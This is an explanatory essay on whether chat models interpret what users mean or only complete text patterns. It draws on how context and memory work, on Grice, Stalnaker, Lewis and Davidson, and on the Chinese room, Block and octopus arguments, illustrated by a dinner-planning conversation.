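# Do language models understand what users mean across a conversation, or only complete patterns?

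## How a chat model takes part in a conversation

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that could follow it. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users' messages. Over a long exchange, these models follow instructions, change course when the user corrects them, ask questions and adjust their style. People do these things mostly by working out what the other person means. Researchers disagree about whether chat models do so too, or only continue text in patterns they learned in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over even a simple case. When someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, a model can infer that the colleague is probably not much admired, but researchers still dispute whether that inference counts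 as understanding.

The following invented conversation contains most of the difficulties. A user asks a chat model to plan seven dinners for the week. The model's list includes a ham and pea soup, a stir-fry with soy sauce, a roast chicken and baked salmon. The user then says the shopping must not cost more than $60, and the model replaces the salmon with an omelette. In a third message, the user wonders about going vegetarian this week, and the model offers seven meatless dinners. In the fourth, the user says to forget that because meat is fine, and the model restores the list it had before the vegetarian one. In the fifth, the user says the plan is for their grandmother, who is on a low-salt diet.

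The conversation has run for nine turns, counting each message as one turn, and the model is about to write the tenth. The user still has three requirements: seven dinners, a cost of at most $60, and little salt. The user no longer requires vegetarian food, although the conversation still contains the word "vegetarian" and a complete meatless menu that the model wrote. The user has not mentioned ham or soy sauce, but both are very salty, so a good reply changes the soup and the stir-fry, checks what the replacements cost, and leaves the roast chicken more or less alone. It is also unclear whether the grandmother will eat by herself.

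### What the model receives

The model keeps nothing of the conversation between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, calls each request to a model "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a program sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Working with messages* describes the same design for Claude. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, but the earlier text still goes into the model each time, and OpenAI charges for it as input. So when the grandmother comes up, the model receives all nine turns. The text a model receives for its next reply, including earlier turns, is called its context.

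The model therefore has no memory of its earlier replies apart from the text in the context. Anthropic points out that these replies need not come from the model, since a programmer can write them. If someone inserted a reply promising a week of vegetarian meals, the model could check it only against the rest of the context.

Before the messages reach the model, software joins them into a single sequence and adds markers that show who is speaking. *Chat templates*, documentation from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, stresses that all such models continue a sequence, whether or not they have been trained for chat. Two chat models trained from the same base model can use different markers, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead. In the dinner conversation,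 it might add more facts about the grandmother.

The sequence is made up of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at one position using information from other positions. The numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

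Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that attention lets the state at any position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and that the model produces its answer from the state at the last position. The model's internal state at the word "vegetarian" is therefore the same whether or not the user later drops the idea. Any record the model has that the vegetarian week is off must form at positions in or after the fourth message, and the reply must then draw on that record even though all seven meatless dinners are still available to attention.

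At the end of this process, the model has a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling rule picks one, the software adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again to choose the next one, until the reply is complete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample a user gets. The same nine turns can lead to a careful low-salt plan on one run and to ham soup on another, so a single reply, however good or bad, is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

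### What carries over

In Lin's account, a chat system can hold information in three places: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the context, and storage outside the model. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so it does not learn about the grandmother in the way it learned that ham is salty. If the user opens a new chat without any memory feature, the model will not have the information about the diet and the budget.

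Many products now have such a feature. ChatGPT has had one since April 2024, at first as a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later versions, in which a background process goes through past chats and keeps an updated summary of what may be useful. One of the company's own examples is a user who once mentioned being vegetarian and who should get vegetarian suggestions when asking about meals in a later chat. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude writes files during one conversation and reads them back in another. What comes back from storage comes back as text in the context, so these tools change what the model receives and leave the way it produces a reply as it was. (They can also spoil an experiment. A model that already has a note about the low-salt diet has much less to work out.)

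In a long conversation, the model may not receive every earlier message again. The current Claude models can take up to a million tokens, far more than the dinner plan needs, but Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows, and that chat applications may drop the oldest messages first. If that happened in the dinner conversation, the $60 limit would be lost well before the mention of the grandmother. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes another method, in which the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary alone. A summary that included the vegetarian idea but not its withdrawal would mislead a human reader as well as a model. It is therefore worth checking that a forgotten requirement was still in the context before counting it as a failure of understanding.

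### Where the replies come from

Training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Most developers publish few details, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a first stage of training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. Those 100 billion included some instructions and worked reasoning. Even a "base" model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, may therefore have been trained on a good deal of text in which someone asks for something and gets it.

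Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually in several stages. The model imitates example replies, learns to prefer the better of two candidate replies, and receives rewards for answers that score well. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days, compared with about 47 for the earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues also trained the everyday chat version on preference data from multi-turn conversations. Such a model has been trained to choose replies mid-conversation, and it may be thoroughly familiar with sequences like the dinner plan, in which a user suggests an idea, drops it and returns to the old plan.

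On one influential view, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of an assistant. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the knowledge, and so objects to the popular picture of it as a removable filter on top of a neutral core. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found some support for both views. The models' internal representation of a text mostly stayed the same after post-training, but their answers about it could become considerably better or worse. A model's polite and attentive manner may well come from post-training while its capacity to connect ham with salt does not, so the manner is weak evidence for the capacity.

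Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Olmo 3 has a "Think" version that does this and an "Instruct" version that replies directly. On receiving the fifth message, a reasoning model might first write that the budget still applies, the vegetarian idea has been dropped and the soup has to change. The model produces these notes one token at a time, like any other text, and the rest of the reply can draw on them. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that such notes improve performance on tasks that involve logic and relations. Whether the notes are still available at the next turn depends on the product. According to Anthropic, the newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in the context by default, while older ones lose it and have to start again from the visible messages. A note that correctly lists what the user wants resembles a record that an interpreter would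 keep, but the model learned to write such notes by imitation and reward, as it learned everything else, and it has not yet been shown that the plan depends on the note.

### Two readings of the same replies

On the first reading, the model has interpretive understanding, meaning that it works out what the user means and wants from what they write, and revises that view for good reasons as the conversation goes on. Theories of interpretation address what exactly this requires. On the second reading, the model completes patterns, producing a continuation that resembles earlier text without a usable record of what the user wants.

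Everything above is compatible with both the view that language models understand users and the view that they only complete patterns. The fact that a model predicts one token at a time does not establish the second view. Keller and Eisenmann compare the training objective with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can lead to complicated internal processes, but this does not show that it has done so in language models. Fluent prose cannot show it either, because models are trained to produce it whether or not they understand. There are also arguments, such as John Searle's Chinese room, that running a program could never be enough for understanding, whatever the replies are like.

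The word "understanding" tends to raise two separate questions, whether the model is conscious and whether it has moral status. This section is only about understanding, which Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat as a relation between a system and a target. Here the system is the chat model with its context, and the target is what the user means. One can ask whether that relation holds without asking whether the model feels anything. Consciousness and moral status are also separate from each other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a conscious system might have no experiences that are good or bad for it, and so perhaps no claim to moral concern. Several of the philosophers surveyed in *Artificial Persons* (2026) think that an AI system could have welfare or moral standing without being conscious.

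In the dinner conversation, the budget message barely helps to tell the readings apart, because cheaper menus are both what the user wants and what usually follows a request to spend less. The vegetarian request is more informative. If the model keeps track of what the user wants, it should stop following that request once the user withdraws it, however much of the context is about vegetarian food. If it only completes patterns, meatless dishes should reappear in later versions of the plan, and more of them the longer the vegetarian menu was. This prediction is not firm, because "forget that" is a common phrase and what usually follows it is also a familiar pattern. An indirect withdrawal, such as a remark that the butcher had already delivered, would be a harder test.

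The fifth message separates the two readings further because it changes the plan without naming a dish. A model that interprets the message should replace the soup and the stir-fry, keep the new dishes within the $60 budget, and remove soy sauce from the shopping list if there is one. A pattern completer could easily write a reply that sounds right, with a kind word about the grandmother, but that only labels the old menu "low-salt" and leaves the ham in it. Or it could produce a typical low-salt menu for an elderly person that ignores the budget. Neither mistake would be conclusive. The model may not connect ham with salt, for example, which one can test by putting all the requirements into a single message and checking whether the ham is still there.

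It is also unclear whether the dinners are for one person or two. Seven dinners for one cost much less than seven for two, so the number of people could determine whether the roast chicken is affordable. A model that interprets what the user means has a reason to ask, or at least to state an assumption, unless the user has already said that the grandmother lives and eats alone. If the model's questions come from pattern completion, they should depend on whether messages like this one usually get a question in reply, and the model might ask even when the user has already given the answer.

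## Theories of what interpreting a speaker requires

"Working out what the user means and wants" is too loose a description to test a chat model against. Philosophers and psychologists have developed stricter accounts, though mostly for human hearers. The most relevant ones here come from the philosophers Paul Grice, Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and Donald Davidson and the psychologist Herbert Clark. Together they yield three requirements for interpreting a speaker, and one can check each against a transcript such as the dinner conversation.

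### Intentions and what they imply

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken, because their meaning depends on what the conductor intends by them. But intending someone to believe something is not enough for meaning. A person who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, yet does not mean anything by the handkerchief. Being open about the intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he intended. Grice concludes that to mean something is, roughly, to intend an utterance to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. With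 a request, the effect is usually an action.

Grice adds that the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must be a reason for its response, not merely a cause. Suppose a man blushes whenever he recognizes a certain grunt as a request to blush. Grice doubts that the grunt means anything, since the man has no control over blushing. A model that produced meatless menus whenever its context contained a request for them would closely resemble this man. Grice offers no test for telling reasons from causes in a case like the model's, but one sign of a reason is that other reasons can outweigh it or that it can stop applying, as the request for meatless menus should once the user withdraws it.

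Hearers normally assume that a speaker means what people usually mean by the same words. When they are in doubt, they look at what the speaker is trying to do. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

Speakers also convey things they do not state. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice describes a driver who says they are out of petrol and a passer-by who replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver can conclude that it is probably open. Grice calls such a suggestion an implicature. It depends on the assumption that speakers cooperate, which for Grice means that they give enough information, avoid saying what they believe to be false, stay relevant and express themselves clearly. The example of the colleague praised only for being on time resembles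 another of Grice's, a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance.

A hearer may grasp an implicature intuitively, but Grice requires that an argument could replace the intuition. The argument can draw on the words, the context, background knowledge and the fact that both people have all of this available. In the dinner conversation, the fifth message literally states only who will eat the meals and what diet she is on. But the user is planning those meals, and the diet would be irrelevant unless the menu had to suit it. A reader can therefore argue that the message sets a requirement for the menu, and a model that only offered sympathy would have missed what the user meant.

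### What the participants take as settled

Hearers draw such conclusions against a background that changes as people talk. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) starts from common belief, which is what everyone in a group believes, believes that everyone believes, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common belief, and they can be wrong about it. If the user thinks it is obvious that the grandmother lives alone and the model has been pricing meals for two, they are working from different presuppositions, and several turns may pass before either notices.

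Common ground can also include things nobody believes, because people sometimes assume something for the length of an argument, or join in a pretence, and then drop it. García-Carpintero (2016) notes that Stalnaker therefore defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which includes belief as well as attitudes such as assumption and presumption. In the case of the vegetarian week, the model was right to work out what the week would look like, but it had no grounds for treating vegetarian food as a lasting commitment, because the user had only wondered about it.

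von Fintel (2000), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, describes how the common ground grows. At each point there is a set of possible worlds that fit everything the participants take for granted. If they accept a new statement, they add it to the common ground, and the worlds in which it is false drop out of the set. One can adapt this to requests by imagining the set of all weekly plans that would suit the user. The budget removes the plans that cost more than $60, and the vegetarian idea removes the plans with meat. When the user says to forget that, the plans with meat have to come back while the expensive ones stay out. A hearer who had kept only the shrunken set could not do this. It takes a record of which requirement removed which plans.

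Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares such a record to the score in baseball, which includes strikes, balls and outs as well as runs. The score depends on what the players have done so far and determines what they may correctly do next. A conversation's score includes what the speakers presuppose and which courses of action are permissible. In one of Lewis's examples, a master controls a slave by speaking. The boundary of what the slave may do moves inward when the master forbids something and outward when the master relents, but Lewis admits that the rules do not always determine exactly where it ends up. Similarly, "Forget that" clearly permits meat again, but it is less clear whether the user wants the earlier menu back or would be happy with a new one.

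The score also affects what words refer to. For Lewis, "the cat" refers to the most salient cat, which may be the one dashing about the room or, after enough talk about it, one in New Zealand. Suppose the meatless menu included a lentil soup. If the user goes back to meat and then asks for less of "the soup", they almost certainly mean the ham and pea soup, even though the model wrote about the lentil soup more recently.

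A speaker who says that all Fred's children are asleep can make it common ground that Fred has children, provided nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. It is one way conversation differs sharply from baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules. Accommodation makes conversation efficient, but it also lets an unchallenged mistake become part of what everyone assumes. If the model prices the dinners for two and the user does not notice, the next few turns may rest on that number.

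Lewis does not try to say what a speaker's mental record of the score consists of. Anything that changes with the history of the conversation in the way the score should change can count as the scoreboard. This definition is helpful for chat models because it leaves open whether a record of what the user wants consists of written notes or internal activity. It rules out the transcript itself, which still contains the word "vegetarian" exactly as the user wrote it.

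Clark's work concerns how speakers make sure that they have the same things in the common ground. On his account, saying something is only half of a contribution to a conversation. The other half comes when the listener gives some evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a relevant next remark or a paraphrase, and the speaker accepts that evidence. How much evidence people need depends on what they are doing. A vague "mm" will do for gossip, whereas a pharmacist may ask a customer to repeat a dose. Clark calls the process grounding. In the dinner conversation, a reply that states "for one person" gives the user a chance to object before the shopping is done, and a direct question would do the same at the cost of an extra turn. (How often people and models actually do either is a matter for conversation logs.)

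### Davidson's prior and passing theories

Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) considers the extreme case of an interpreter who meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language and has no dictionary or translator. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that the interpreter must first discover which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. The interpreter can know that the speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. If the speaker makes the same sounds each time it starts to rain, the interpreter can guess that they mean it is raining, and check the guess against what the speaker says and does later.

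What people hold true, however, depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. A user who calls baked salmon a cheap dinner may have a false belief about the price of fish, or may be comparing it with a restaurant meal. Davidson addresses this problem with the principle of charity: the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, and looks for meanings that fit. The problem also arises between speakers of the same language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* says that such a theory should make sense of speakers one meets "in the field or, simply, in line at the supermarket".

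Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* considers speakers who misuse a language they share with their hearers. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her hearers understand her because the usual meaning would be absurd and the sound of the words suggests the right one. No rule of English that anyone had learned beforehand gives "epitaphs" this meaning, which is a problem for the ordinary view that people understand each other because they have learned the same rules for connecting words with meanings.

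Davidson therefore distinguishes a hearer's prior theory from the passing theory. The prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret this speaker. It includes ordinary English and anything the hearer has gathered from the speaker's role, character and earlier remarks. The passing theory is how the hearer interprets the utterance when it comes. The speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use. Communication succeeds completely when their passing theories match, even if their prior theories differ a good deal, as they do when someone meets Mrs Malaprop for the first time.

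Davidson uses the word "theory" to describe what an interpreter can do, and he explicitly makes no claim about what the interpreter consciously knows or how the brain works.

A speaker can also change a word's meaning on purpose, but only by giving the hearer enough information to work out the new meaning. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument", which Alice cannot know until he tells her. The philosopher Alfred MacKay accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing Humpty Dumpty's view that words mean whatever the speaker chooses. Donnellan replied that if he ended his answer with "There's glory for you", readers would understand him. Davidson agrees, because MacKay's mention of Humpty Dumpty had given readers the background they needed, and without it the same words would have meant something else.

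Suppose the user in the dinner conversation says they will call any meal that leaves enough for the next day's lunch a "Sunday dinner", and then asks for a Sunday dinner on Wednesday. The model should suggest something like a big pot of bean stew rather than a traditional roast that leaves nothing over. If the user then asks how many Sunday dinners the plan contains, the model should count every meal that leaves enough for lunch, whatever day it falls on. Davidson makes this point about Mrs Malaprop: when one word takes over the role of another, it takes over all of its logical connections to other words and sentences. But Grice had observed that a speaker who declares a new use for a familiar expression may slip back into the old one. If a cousin is later said to be coming over for Sunday dinner, the user probably means dinner on Sunday.

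For a chat model, the redefinition is a better test than the malapropism. If a user typed that the grandmother was on a "low-podium diet", the model would probably suggest a low-sodium menu, but having trained on a lot of misspelled text, it might only be making a familiar kind of correction. It is much less likely to have seen "Sunday dinner" used to mean Wednesday's stew, and the phrase's usual associations would favour a roast.

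Davidson argues from these cases that what people learn in advance is not enough for them to understand each other. When they do understand each other, in his view, they share a passing theory that may last for only a single utterance. They get from what they already know to this theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom" and some rough maxims, not by strict rules. He concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is the shared system of rules that many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

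Davidson's argument shows that a large stock of learned word meanings would not be enough to interpret a speaker. It does not show that chat models cannot interpret speakers merely because everything they have learned is fixed before the conversation starts. Human hearers also arrive with what they have already learned, and Davidson argues that they use it to build something new, a passing theory. A model's internal activity depends on the whole context, so the model could in principle build something that works as a passing theory.

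### Three demands

Put together, these accounts suggest that a hearer interprets a speaker to the extent that the hearer does the following:

1. treats the speaker's words as evidence of what the speaker wants;
2. keeps what is in effect apart from what somebody merely said;
3. carries a change through to everything that depends on it.

The idea that words are evidence of what a speaker means comes from Grice's work on intentions and Davidson's on passing theories. This evidence can be strong or weak, and it can support conclusions beyond what the words literally say. The user's remark about the budget is strong evidence of a firm limit, while wondering about going vegetarian is weak evidence of a passing interest. The grandmother's diet is also evidence about the ham soup. The words don't specify everything, such as the number of people eating, and a hearer who treats them as evidence should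 notice what is missing.

The distinction between what someone said and what is in effect comes from Stalnaker and Lewis. A requirement is in effect if the user still wants it. Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian meals but drops the idea by the tenth turn. The requirement is no longer in effect, but the model should remember both the idea and that the user dropped it, because the user may later ask for the recipe for one of the meatless dishes or decide that Tuesday could be vegetarian after all.

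Stalnaker's account of common belief and Davidson's remarks on changed words support the demand to carry changes through. In an example of Stalnaker's, two Californians are sitting together when the lights go out. If it was already common belief between them that the clocks stop when the lights go out, it immediately becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped, and neither has to say so. In the dinner conversation, the diet and the saltiness of ham together rule out the soup, so revising the plan means replacing the soup and adjusting the budget and shopping list, not just adding a sentence about salt.

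A model can also change too much. A reply that replaces all seven dinners might satisfy every requirement, but it would discard choices the user has seen and not objected to. No one can trace every consequence of a change, either. Stalnaker's point covers only the obvious ones, and it is debatable whether the salt in the omelette's cheese is obvious.

### Understanding a language, a subject and a person

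A model may fail one of these demands for reasons that have little to do with the user. Chen and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a system should understand, since understanding a programming language, for example, may be a different matter from understanding a person. To give the low-salt reply, the model needs enough English to know what "low-salt" means and enough knowledge of food to know that soy sauce is salty. It also needs to work out what this user wants, given the budget, the abandoned vegetarian week and the grandmother. A model could have either kind of understanding without the other, for example by working out what the user wants but wrongly believing that ham is low in salt. The three demands mainly concern the user, though the demand to carry changes through also requires knowledge of the subject.

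These three demands cover only part of what people usually mean by understanding a person. Chen and colleagues note a view on which one cannot truly understand someone's grief without some experience of what grief is like. A model could meet all three demands in the dinner conversation without knowing what it is like to worry about a grandmother's health. Chen and colleagues also describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The therapist has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that talking to them would have left it in exactly the same state. If it seems wrong to say that the therapist understands the second Alex, then understanding a person may depend partly on a shared history.

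Understanding also comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements, while EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But LOOK-UP cannot answer when a time is missing from its table. A model that had effectively memorized popular low-salt menus might likewise beat one that reasoned about ingredients, as long as users asked for ordinary things.

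What makes understanding deeper depends on how understanding is defined. If it is something inside a system, such as a model of the situation, Chen and colleagues suggest that a deeper model includes more basic principles. If it is an ability, it is deeper when the system succeeds more widely, including on questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as how the menu would have changed if the grandmother had been avoiding sugar instead. On either view, replacing the ham soup but leaving the soy sauce in the stir-fry shows more understanding than leaving both, and less than replacing both within the budget. Davidson similarly allows that much can be right in communication even when something is wrong.

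### Does the criterion ask too much?

One might object that Davidson's interpreter is a person who has beliefs and shares a world with the speaker, and that a chat model does neither. In an essay on self-knowledge, Davidson describes two people trying to communicate who speak unrelated languages. The speaker can only apply sounds consistently to objects and situations that seem apparent to the hearer, and the hearer can only watch how the sounds fit with what happens. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that, for Davidson, this triangle of speaker, interpreter and world also settles what a belief is about, by picking out one of its many causes. A model trained only on text lacks this connection to the world, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others, have argued that such training therefore cannot produce understanding.

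Both parts of the objection, about beliefs and about the world, have replies. On the reading in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson took beliefs to be constructs in the theories that people use to interpret one another and explain what they do, not objects stored in the mind. Whether a model has beliefs would then depend on how well such a theory fits its behaviour, not on finding a belief inside it. Chen and colleagues report the argument that models are connected to the world through the people who wrote their training text. People today likewise refer to Napoleon, whom none of them has met, through a long chain of other speakers. A model's connection to its user is also shorter than its connection to ham, since the user's wishes directly cause the messages that the model receives.

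These replies do not fully answer the objection. A historian who has never met Napoleon has met other people, and *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* assumes that the interpreter already has a mature set of concepts. Seeing a model remove the soy sauce will not persuade someone who doubts that models have concepts. It is safer to treat the three demands as necessary for interpreting a speaker and to leave open whether they are sufficient. The demands still distinguish a model that drops the vegetarian menu when the user does from one that keeps returning to it, and that difference matters whether or not the objection succeeds.

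The criterion may also be too strict for people. A host who knows that a guest cannot eat nuts may still serve a cake made with ground almonds. People forget what others have told them, act on cancelled plans, and reschedule a meeting without rebooking their train. It would be strange to conclude from such lapses that people do not understand each other.

Part of the answer is that the demands apply to particular utterances. One can say that the host understood the guest's warning but later failed to apply it to the cake, without judging the host's understanding in general. Davidson suggests that how often two people converge on the same passing theory could measure how far they share a language. One can likewise count how often a model meets the demands, and under what conditions.

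That count needs a comparison with real people. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who has criticized researchers for comparing AI systems with idealized humans. A fair test would give human readers the same nine turns of the dinner conversation in writing and ask them to revise the menu, since some of them would surely miss the soy sauce. It would also look at what happens after someone points out one mistake. A host who hears "almonds" will usually see the problem at once and take the marzipan off the menu too.

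## Arguments over whether conversation can show understanding

Counting how often a model meets these demands makes sense only if behaviour can be evidence of understanding, and several philosophers and linguists have argued that it cannot. The claim that conversing well is evidence of understanding, as wet streets are evidence of rain, is different from the claim that conversing well is understanding. Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Treating a pass as sufficient for having a mind confuses having excellent evidence for something with its being true (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2011). Some of the best-known arguments against machine understanding refute the claim that conversing well is understanding but do not rule out conversation as evidence.

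### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to some researchers' conclusion that a program by Roger Schank literally understood stories because it could answer questions about them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

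Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a large quantity of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside hand in more symbols. By following the rules, he hands back symbols that happen to be excellent answers to questions about a story, as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out like this:

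1. The man in the room does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. The man does not understand any Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, the man would understand it.
4. So running the program is not enough, and the same goes for any other program.

If the dinner conversation had been in Chinese, the man could have removed the ham soup from the menu without knowing that the symbols were about soup.

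Hardly anyone disputes that the man knows no Chinese. According to the systems reply, what matters is whether the whole system understands it, including the man, the rules and the scratch paper, and his ignorance doesn't settle that. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also thinks the reply would count too many things as understanding, including stomachs, which process information at some level of description.

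Memorizing the rules does not settle the matter, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. A woman's immune system may tell apart two viruses that she has never heard of. Searle could reply that the immune system does so only in the loose sense in which an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that a memorized program would understand Chinese only in that sense too. But someone who accepts the systems reply denies this claim about the program, and the thought experiment gives them no further reason to change their mind.

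Some of the argument's appeal may also come from imagining how it feels to shuffle symbols one cannot read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that running a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle responds by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this and still only matches shapes. Again, his ignorance counts against the robot only if he is the one who has to understand. Searle's better point is that anyone who thinks the body makes a difference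 has already admitted that running a program is not enough for understanding. In any case, the robot reply does not help the case for a chat model that receives only text.

Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to believe it had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He thinks people should give up that belief once they can explain the behaviour in another way, especially if they know that the robot runs a formal program. Everyone knows that chat models run programs, but nobody can yet explain in much detail how the arithmetic leads from a remark about a grandmother to a menu without ham. It is therefore not obvious that there is an explanation of their behaviour that could replace understanding.

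### A machine that looks up every reply

Unlike Searle's argument, which applies to every possible program, Ned Block's applies only to programs that work in the wrong way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message from the user, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would pass a Turing test of that length, but any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the conversations. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

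One can work out roughly how many conversations the machine would need for an exchange of 20 turns, ten by the user and ten by the machine. Suppose that every message is 20 words long, and that at each point about ten different words could sensibly come next. There are then 10²⁰ sensible messages, and the number of sensible conversations is

(10²⁰)²⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The machine can manage with fewer, because it needs only one reply to whatever the user has said so far. It still has to allow for everything the user might say in ten messages, which takes

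(10²⁰)¹⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

stored conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. These assumptions are crude, but more cautious ones do not rescue the machine. If only two words could come next at each point, there would be about a million possible messages and 10⁶⁰ conversations. Even if every one of the roughly six trillion tokens in Olmo 3's training text had been a complete conversation, the text would have been too small by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷.

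So no chat model can work like Block's machine. In their survey of the current debate, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reach the same conclusion from experiments. Language models memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only a limited amount, and they also produce text that is not in their training data. This does not refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

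The calculation also does not rule out a model that relies on learned shortcuts, because a shortcut can cover an enormous number of conversations without storing any of them. For example, the rule "when the user says to forget that, go back to the plan before the last suggestion" applies whatever the plan is about. In the dinner conversation, it would correctly bring back the meat. But if the user had accepted the vegetarian menu, asked what lentils cost, and then said "forget that" about the lentil question, the rule would wrongly throw out the whole menu.

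Not everyone accepts that the process matters. Block describes functionalists who say that if they discovered their best friend's head was full of little people running a program, they would not think the friend any less intelligent, because the discovery would make no difference to anything the friend did or might do. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system can have a mind if its inputs and outputs are organized like those of a human brain, whatever the structure inside. Researchers can study chat models without settling this dispute. Block's machine is unusual because its bad method never shows in its answers, whereas a question about lentils is enough to expose the "forget that" rule.

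### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things they talk about, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

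In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to convey. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent. They add that intents are about something outside language, while a language model's training data consist only of expressions, or "form". They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Their definition is close to Grice's account and makes the argument directly relevant to whether a model can work out what a user wants.

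One reply is that a model can refer to things through the people who wrote its training text, much as people today refer to Napoleon through earlier speakers. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, add an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke of a speaker whose beliefs about the logician Kurt Gödel are all false but who still refers to him by name.

Millière and Buckner see a difficulty with this reply. Kripke required that a speaker intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers respond that training a model to reproduce human usage can replace this intention, and others respond that reference never required it. Another group says that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its connections to other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such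 machines exist. Text contains a great deal of information about these connections.

These arguments are mostly about words like "ham". A model could use "ham" to refer to ham and still fail to work out that the user wants the soup off the menu. Millière and Buckner report a more relevant puzzle. Models seem able to invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn out of text characters, and they cannot have inherited those meanings from anyone. Likewise, a model could get the user's new meaning for "Sunday dinner" only from the conversation.

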